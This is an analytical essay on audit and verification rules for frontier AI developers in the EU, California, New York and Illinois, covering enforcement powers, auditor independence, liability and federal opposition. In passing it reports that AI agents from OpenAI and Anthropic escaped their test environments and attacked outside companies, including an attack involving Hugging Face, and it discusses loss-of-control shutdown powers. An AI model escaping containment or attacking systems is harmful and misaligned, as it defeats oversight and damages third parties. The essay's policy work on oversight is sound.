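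Officials also depend on developers to report incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). The complaint is a little unfair to OpenAI, which disclosed its model's involvement one day after discovering it. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. The weakness is in this rule, because the deadline doesn't start running until the developer makes that discovery. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could have told it about the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June.

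Before August, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". That period is already more than half over, and a demand for documents is the mildest of the Commission's new powers.

### Binding developers based elsewhere

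Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the Union has no general authority over what they do at home. Its power over them comes from controlling access to a market of about 450 million people. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever its headquarters are. A provider from outside the Union normally has to appoint a representative inside it to receive officials' demands.

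Fines based on worldwide turnover give those demands force. If fines were based only on European sales, a large American developer might treat them as a minor cost of doing business there. The Commission has also held more than the local subsidiary responsible. It addressed the X decision to the platform's Irish company, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally, on the grounds that they formed a single economic unit. It would probably try the same approach with a frontier developer that has a small office in Dublin.

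European rules can also change what a company does elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect." A company that finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world may follow the strictest rules everywhere. Safety testing fits this pattern fairly well because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If an outside evaluator finds before the European launch that the model helps people make pathogens, and the developer fixes the problem, American users benefit too. The effect is weaker for features that a company can switch off by region.

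The arrangement is legitimate in roughly the same way as food inspection. A foreign exporter has no right to sell in the Union on its own terms, and European legislators answer to the people its product may harm. Companies can also contest the Commission's decisions in court. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations as very large platforms, lost in the EU's General Court, and have appealed.

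Foreign governments can still push back. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Such threats may make the Commission slower to act against an American AI developer, though they do not weaken its legal authority. Albert already attributes some of the caution in enforcing the DSA to the prospect of such a reaction.

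### Withdrawal, delay and open models

A developer can avoid the rules by keeping a product out of the Union. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release in the Union its new models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. TikTok withdrew a European scheme that rewarded people for watching videos after the Commission opened a case over its failure to assess the risks beforehand. A company that leaves loses customers, so a threat to withdraw a single product or feature is more credible than a threat to leave entirely, especially from a developer that already earns billions in Europe.

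If a developer withdrew its model from the Union, Europeans would still face much of the danger. A chatbot that isn't offered there can't mislead many people there, but a criminal in another country could use the same model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a model that escaped from a test in California could do so without any customer's involvement. The Commission would also have lost its main source of leverage over the developer.

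Delay causes a milder version of the same problem. A company might release a model in the United States several months before offering it in Europe. The AI Office can then learn from other people's experience, but Europeans bear some of the risk in the meantime. The act also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory abroad, like OpenAI's research model in July, may fall largely outside the Commission's reach.

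Models with public weights are even harder to control. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw such a model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, and attackers can keep using them. If the developer has no staff, sales or property in Europe, the Commission may also be unable to collect a fine.

For open-weight models, an inspection is useful mainly before release, when the developer can still fix the model or keep the weights private. The AI Act does not require official approval before release, so the AI Office would have to know that the model was coming and act in time. The act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. This gives the office some warning if the developer complies, but the office also needs staff free to respond.

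## California and New York: audit duties dropped, auditors regulated

Many AI companies have their headquarters in California, which gives the state leverage over them that the European Union lacks. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill that would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and legislators in New York proposed a similar duty in 2025. Neither duty became law. California instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. California has also passed laws to regulate AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one.

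### The audit clause in SB 1047

California's *SB 1047*, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. From January 2026, a developer of such a model would have had to hire an independent auditor each year. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, shown it unredacted documents, published a redacted version of the report and let the state's Attorney General see the rest.

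The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's safety duties. One duty was not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster. To check compliance with it, the auditor would have had to judge how much risk is unreasonable, so the audit would have been partly an adequacy assessment.

Several of the largest developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him as calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) explains that he objected mainly that the bill singled out large models regardless of their risk and ignored dangerous small ones. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation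 May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that he found the bill too burdensome for developers.

The objection about size has some merit, since a small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. This supports selecting models by what they can do, or covering more of them, but it doesn't justify exempting large models from outside audits. The objection also can't explain why the audit requirement disappeared, because California's next law still selected developers by computing power but left out the audit.

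### What SB 53 requires instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on it. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The main duties of a large developer are to:

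- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
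- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish those who do.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A developer must disclose whether outsiders examined its model, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

An earlier draft of SB 53 contained an audit duty that would have started in 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same changes raised the revenue threshold, so the strictest rules applied to fewer companies. The analysis is the clearest evidence that legislators gave up the audit duty to get the rest of the bill passed, even though companies would have had more than four years to prepare.

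Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning in their study of the law. Legislating too early may lock in precautions that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. Officials can then use what they learn to guide stricter rules.

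This is a good argument against having the state prescribe particular safety tests, since it may not know which are useful. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the best ones, so the argument is weak against compliance audits. Such audits would also produce the evidence that the approach depends on. The 2025 experts themselves favoured outside evaluation, and Jackson reports their concern that developers don't always volunteer information about their data, security and testing.

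SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials can read what developers send them, hear from whistleblowers and go to court, but they have no routine power to send inspectors to a developer. The duty to report incidents covers only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

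Singer and colleagues think California should go beyond SB 53 and build up its capacity for evaluation. Cuéllar, who helped write their study, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Their reasoning can be judged on its merits, but the moves show how few people work on these questions. A state looking for independent auditors will have to recruit from the same small group.

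### What happened to the audit in New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. An early draft would have required a yearly outside audit. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 made those changes, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

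New York's enacted law does not require audits, though some published accounts still say it does, and accounts disagree about when the audit clause was removed. A later bill by Gounardes, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), makes the absence clear, because it would add a definition of "third party verifier" and a new section requiring developers to hire one. The bill also reproduces the enacted list of violations for which New York's Attorney General can seek a fine. Developers can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own safety framework, but not for failing to undergo an audit.

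The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Once the act is in force, New York will be able to punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, as California already can. But neither state assigns anyone to check regularly whether developers follow their frameworks, so officials have to rely on whistleblowers, visible accidents or the developers' own reports to learn of violations.

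### New York's verifier bills

Gounardes introduced his bill in May 2026, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed in July with the same text. Under both bills, a large developer would have to hire a verifier every year to answer four questions:

- Did the developer follow its safety framework, and where did it fail to?
- Which parts of the framework are too vague to check properly?
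- Were the developer's redactions to its published documents lawful?
- Do its statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk conflict with what the verifier found?

The second question would discourage developers from protecting themselves with vague promises. The verifier could not fail a framework for being too weak, but it could tell the state that a promise such as "we test models appropriately" is impossible to check. The fourth question would make it risky for a developer to give the public reassurances that its records contradict.

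The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted versions of its published documents, everything it had sent to the state office that administers the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the review. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days. This arrangement avoids much of the First Amendment problem of making a company announce a conclusion it rejects, although the developer would still have to link to the summary from its website. The state office and the Attorney General could read the full report on request, and the bills would exempt the report from New York's public-records law.

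The bills are less strict about who does the work. Until 2029 a developer could hire any verifier, as long as neither held a financial stake in the other. After that it could choose only from verifiers accredited by the state office, which would have to write the accreditation rules by July 2028. The office could also temporarily ban a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers. The bills forbid making the fee depend on the result, but a developer could still replace a critical verifier with a friendlier one the next year, as X did with its auditor in Europe. The developer would have a strong reason to do so, since a finding that it broke its framework could lead directly to a fine. The bills could easily add a ban on changing verifiers without the office's consent.

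Neither bill has become law. The Senate sent its version to the Committee on Internet and Technology, and the Assembly sent its own to the Committee on Science and Technology. If they do not pass before New York's two-year legislative term ends on December 31, 2026, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. SB 813 states outright that it does not require audits, and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the system voluntary.

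AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets minimum rules for AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

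According to Mondaq, an auditor's report must describe the scope and limits of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, how to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. These requirements are useful because a reader can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one only if the report explains what the auditor did.

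An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matters under review at the client within the previous 12 months. The rule on future jobs is weaker. An early draft of the bill barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI can therefore write a lenient report and apply once the audit ends. The risk is well known from Enron, which hired several people from its auditor.

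SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). The agency will designate as IVOs auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing how to measure those risks. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An IVO must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

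Together, the two laws resemble a system that licenses accountants but doesn't require companies to have their accounts audited. They should make it harder for incompetent firms to sell worthless certificates, and they prepare a group of auditors for any later mandate. But the people most affected by a dangerous developer gain little if that developer never hires an auditor.

### Liability as an inducement

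SB 813 does give developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to help shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The jury would ordinarily have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it did, and the hospital could reply that the auditor never looked at the relevant safeguard.

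An earlier draft offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows in its version history that private organizations would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. The hospital would have had to overcome that presumption. This rule would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the losses from that certifier's mistakes. The final version gives developers a weaker incentive but is safer.

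A rough calculation shows how weak it may be. Suppose a developer expects a 2 percent chance each year of a $500 million lawsuit and thinks a favourable audit would lower its chance of losing from 60 to 50 percent. The audit is then worth 0.02 × 0.10 × $500 million, or $1 million a year. That is more than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit, but no more than the cost of one that uses staff interviews and internal logs.

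The audit's value falls quickly if the developer doubts its own practices. A victim's lawyers could probably obtain an unfavourable report and show it to the jury. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a report, and it would raise the developer's chance of losing to 80 percent, the audit lowers the average chance of losing by only 2.5 percentage points. That makes it worth $250,000, less than the cheapest audit costs. These figures are invented, but others would show the same pattern. The inducement works best on developers that expect to do well, which are the ones that least need an audit.

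It also works poorly for the worst disasters, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. An audit duty does not have this limit, because it applies before any harm occurs.

Liability may still become a stronger motive than it has been. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins, other developers will have more reason to collect evidence that they took care. Mondaq also advises investors to ask for a company's audit record and to follow up if there isn't one, which could put pressure on a developer long before anyone sues it.

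### Verifiers inside the laboratories

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside companies, Newsom moved closer to the policy he had vetoed. He signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, nine days after the two auditor laws. The order moves the deadline for publishing the criteria for IVOs from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and the agency's deadline for setting up the register of auditors from January 2029 to December 1, 2027.

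The order required the agency to report by November 16, 2026, on whether several stronger measures were feasible and likely to work, including making every large frontier developer host IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations, and having IVOs verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce. The order imposed neither measure. A governor can direct state agencies, but a new duty on developers needs a vote of the legislature, and Newsom asked for recommendations that legislators could use.

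The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory outside verification. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

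Neither the governor's list of the main proposals nor the detailed account in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions stationing verifiers inside laboratories. Continuous assessment with adequate access would come close to this in practice. Verifiers who work beside a developer's staff every day can learn things a yearly visitor would miss, such as a warning that nobody passed on. They also risk the "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards warned about.

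As a partial remedy, the report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. Assignment by the state would relieve that pressure, and the Gujarat trial supports the idea, although the auditors there also faced random checks on their work. The report also proposes a levy on auditors' fees to pay for a public computing cluster, but this makes sense only if audits are compulsory, because the levy would discourage voluntary ones.

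The recommendations would also let state officials order a developer to halt a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer would have to obey the order first, but could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. Holding a hearing first is safer for ordinary requests to see records, but it would be too slow if a model were already attacking a power grid.

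None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after he takes office in January. In the written statement that CalMatters quotes, he commits to "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" but does not mention compulsory verification. Legislators gave up audits in SB 53 and could easily do so again. Anthropic has welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation through Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who co-led the 2025 expert group, but supporting the general idea commits a company to little until a bill says who picks the auditor.

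### The objection about conflicting state rules

Software companies complain that each state is inventing its own system. BSA, a trade group for business software makers, told California that a state-specific framework for IVOs was "premature". It welcomed August 24 amendments that removed a proposed state commission and a requirement for the state to write safety standards. Other states are also interested in IVOs, as in Virginia's HB 797. A developer could eventually need separate auditors for California, New York and Illinois, each checking slightly different things.

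The 2025 expert report had already answered part of this objection by arguing that California could align its rules with those of other places to reduce the burden on developers while still protecting its residents. The report also said, as quoted in Government Technology, that state rules can leave room for federal action that offers comparable protection. SB 813 follows this advice by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to try to let companies reuse audits done for similar purposes.

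The objection is weak when applied to the content of an audit. A developer usually has one safety framework and one set of model weights, and whether it ran a particular test is the same fact in every state. New York and Illinois also modelled much of their laws on California's SB 53, so the three states might ask similar questions, which would be an odd reason to drop audits.

Accreditation is a bigger problem. Under New York's bills, developers could use only verifiers accredited by New York from 2029, and the bills have no provision for accepting those designated by California. So few firms are qualified that separate state lists could leave a developer with no auditor that every state accepts. The states could solve this by recognizing one another's auditors and accepting a single report with a short supplement for each state. Congress could also create one national list, but waiting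 for uniform rules would leave developers in most of the country with no duty to be audited in the meantime.

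## Illinois: the first audit duty for frontier developers

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement is part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Much of the rest of the act resembles the other two states' laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. Published summaries differ on what the auditor must examine. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of "model risks and mitigations". CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter to the governor from a technology trade association, describes an audit of compliance with the whole bill. The enacted text requires a narrower audit than either document describes.

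### Who needs an audit, and when

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning. The revenue of affiliated companies also counts, so a large company cannot avoid the duty by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that day, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 72 hours, and publish a report with each new model. Large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to have a safety framework and to have an outsider audit it do not start until January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

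A company that newly meets the definition of a large developer has 90 days before the duty to hire an auditor applies. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer at the start of 2029, and the duty applies from April 1.

The act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor hired in January 2028 would also have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine. The first useful reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

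### Choosing the auditor

The developer picks and pays its auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this test by hiring such experts.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The act does not define a financial interest. An audit firm that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. It is less clear whether a firm has one if it sells the developer consulting services, or if it accepts free use of the developer's models, as METR did during the Hugging Face investigation. If consulting is allowed, Arthur Andersen could probably have met these rules while auditing Enron. If a member of the audit team has a conflict of interest,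 the report must disclose it, but the act does not expressly bar that person from the work.

Illinois also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer, and no limit on how many years the same firm can do the audits. A developer can replace a critical auditor without giving a reason.

### Access and security limits

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept restrictions on taking notes and on copying or keeping documents.

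Such limits make sense for model weights or the details of a safeguard against bioweapons, but the act does not specify how strict they may be. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to support a finding months later. The auditor's best argument would be that accepted auditing standards require a record of the evidence, so a developer that forbids keeping one prevents the kind of audit the law requires.

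The word "materials" is also a problem, because the act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had assembled the data, and auditors of Europe's large platforms have a legal right to answers. In Illinois, a developer may not punish an employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith. The protection is less clear for an engineer who answers an auditor's questions without revealing a violation. A sentence protecting all good-faith conversations with the auditor would fix this.

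### What the audit tests

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics and review it every year. The developer must also publish reports on new models, send Illinois summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, and avoid materially false statements about those risks.

The rules on reporting incidents, registering with the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor therefore has to check whether the developer followed its own plan for handling an incident, but not whether it told the state within 72 hours. Legislators could have included the deadline in the audit, since an auditor already reading the incident log would need little extra time to check it.

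More importantly, the audit does not assess whether the framework is any good. A framework must describe how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, but the developer chooses the threshold. One developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can substantially help a trained biologist make a pathogen. Another might wait until a model can guide a beginner through the whole process. If both keep their promises, both pass the audit, although the second accepts far more risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accurately describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards".

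The audit does touch on quality in one respect, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. An auditor could therefore examine how a company handles warnings like those OpenAI had before the attack on Hugging Face. The framework must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, so the auditor could examine unreleased models too.

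### What the report must disclose

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

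State officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can make the same redactions in the version it shows them. This is a serious weakness, because officials may need the redacted material to know whether they have grounds to sue. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, but it gives officials no right to demand one. The verifier bills in New York would let officials read the full report.

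### A developer that hires no auditor

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue decides not to hire an auditor in 2028. The state should at least know that the company exists, because it had to register in 2027. If it also failed to register, the agency could, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day.

The state next has to find out about the refusal. The developer does not have to give officials its auditor's name or a copy of the contract, and the report has no deadline, so during 2028 officials cannot easily tell a refusal from a slow audit. If the company's website still has no report by early 2029, that would strongly suggest a refusal. An employee who works on safety incidents could tell the Attorney General sooner, and the developer is not allowed to prevent this by contract.

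If the developer cannot show that it hired an auditor, the Attorney General can bring a civil case. Nobody else can sue under the act, so the duty goes unenforced if the Attorney General has other priorities. Before it has to pay anything, the developer can argue in court that the act does not apply to it, that no competent auditor was available, or that the duty is unconstitutional.

If the state wins, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.05 percent of this developer's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with staff interviews and samples of internal logs costs $1 million or more, so a refusal might cost no more than a proper audit in the first year. The maximum rises to $3 million for each later violation. If every missed year counts as one violation, five years of refusal would cost at most $13 million. The act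 does not provide for the state to appoint an auditor, cancel the developer's registration or take its models off the market.

Few large developers would refuse so openly, since their customers and insurers would notice. They would more likely evade the duty by hiring a firm that asks few questions. The Attorney General would then have to prove that the audit fell short of the act's requirements, which is much harder than proving that no audit took place.

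### When an audit finds serious failings

Suppose the developer does hire a competent auditor, who finds that the developer released a model without running two of the tests in its framework. The auditor reports this as a material deviation and recommends a remedy. The developer publishes the finding, with any redactions, within 30 days. It does not have to accept the recommendation or even answer it, whereas a large platform in the European Union has to accept or answer an auditor's recommendation within a month.

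The Attorney General can use the finding, because breaking a safety framework is itself a violation. The maximum penalties are the same $1 million and $3 million. But no official gains the power to halt the model, and the developer can keep selling it while the case is in court.

The state can do even less if the auditor finds a danger that breaks none of the developer's promises. The act does not require the auditor to mention the danger in its report or to warn the state. The developer must report critical safety incidents, but the act defines these mostly as events in which someone has already been harmed.

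A developer can also respond to a bad audit by promising less in its framework. If it deleted the two tests, the next auditor would have nothing to object to. The developer would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could criticize it. Without a minimum standard for frameworks, that criticism is the main obstacle to such a change.

### Sixteen days in May

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first full text of these rules on May 11, 2026, as an amendment to a bill that had been inactive for a year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Legislators from both parties sponsored it.

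The rules changed considerably along the way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11 was looser about auditors and stricter about what the state could learn:

| | Draft of May 11 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Standard for the audit | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
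| Rules on competence, independence and fees | None | Included |
| Failings in the report | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Redactions in the report that officials may request | Only those that federal law requires | Also trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
| Security limits on the auditor | None listed | On-site reading; limits on notes and copies |

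All these changes were already in the second amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly received on May 19. The extra year and the rules on independence improved the bill. The wider redactions made it worse, since the state could have protected secrets by keeping the full report confidential.

Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which the act will cover, endorsed the bill before it passed. Their support may partly reflect self-interest, because a large developer can afford an audit and may prefer a modest law to a stricter one. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators followed the New York and California laws at the urging of industry lobbyists.

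Edly-Allen argued that the state should act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, compared AI to cars and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them. He also pointed to a mass shooting that AI had inspired and an attack on a town's water utility (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). These incidents are good reasons to worry about AI, but they give less support to this law because it deals only with catastrophic risks.

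### The objection that no audit standard exists

The most specific opposition came from NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on NetChoice's behalf that the bill required audits under "generally accepted auditing standards", but that none existed for the safety of frontier models. Nobody certifies auditors for this work either. She said a developer would therefore have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk fines of up to $3 million. She asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or order a study first. The committee approved the bill 12–0 the same day.

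In Bos's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026), NetChoice then asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove the audit requirement. CCIA made a similar request three days later. It recommended that Illinois follow Virginia, which had told a state agency to study whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license independent verification organizations. Pritzker signed the bill without these changes.

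Bos is right that no accepted standard exists for judging whether an AI safeguard works, but the Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer did what it promised. Accountants already have general standards for checking whether an organization has complied with a contract or regulation. These standards cover planning the work, gathering enough evidence and recording it, and an auditor can use them to check whether a developer ran a test before releasing a model. The auditor would need technical experts, which is why the act calls for them.

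The missing standard is a bigger problem for the assessment of internal controls, where two competent auditors could disagree about how much authority a safety team needs. It may also hurt the state more than the developers. A developer can cite almost any serious-looking report as proof of compliance, and the Attorney General would have no official standard for disputing that.

Illinois could have used the almost 18 months between the signing of the act and the first audits to write standards or approve auditors, but the act does not tell any agency to do so. The emergency management agency's first report, which may recommend changes to the law, is not due until January 2029. California may help, since it plans to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027. Otherwise, a judge in a penalty case may be the first official to decide what an adequate audit is, after the developer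 has chosen its auditor. In that case, the judge should impose only a small penalty on a developer that made an honest attempt to comply.

NetChoice's other objections are weaker. Bos complained that the bill banned models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and that its child safety rules depended on a child's emotional distress, but the act contains neither rule. She also warned that the cost would fall hardest on start-ups and drive researchers out of Illinois. But companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the audit, and the duty does not depend on where a developer has its laboratory.

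### The federal government's opposition

Frontier developers sell the same models in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice. President Trump wants to stop states from setting such a standard. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The task force planned to argue that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

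The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify the onerous laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this review was due by March 11, 2026, almost four months before Pritzker signed the Illinois act. The order itself named only Colorado's law, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems.

An executive order directs federal officials but cannot cancel a state law. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state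 law. No federal statute yet covers audits of frontier developers, so the Illinois audit duty has little federal law to conflict with.

Political pressure has worked better than legal argument. A similar bill in Utah stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed", according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Edly-Allen told AP that Illinois was "pretty independent".

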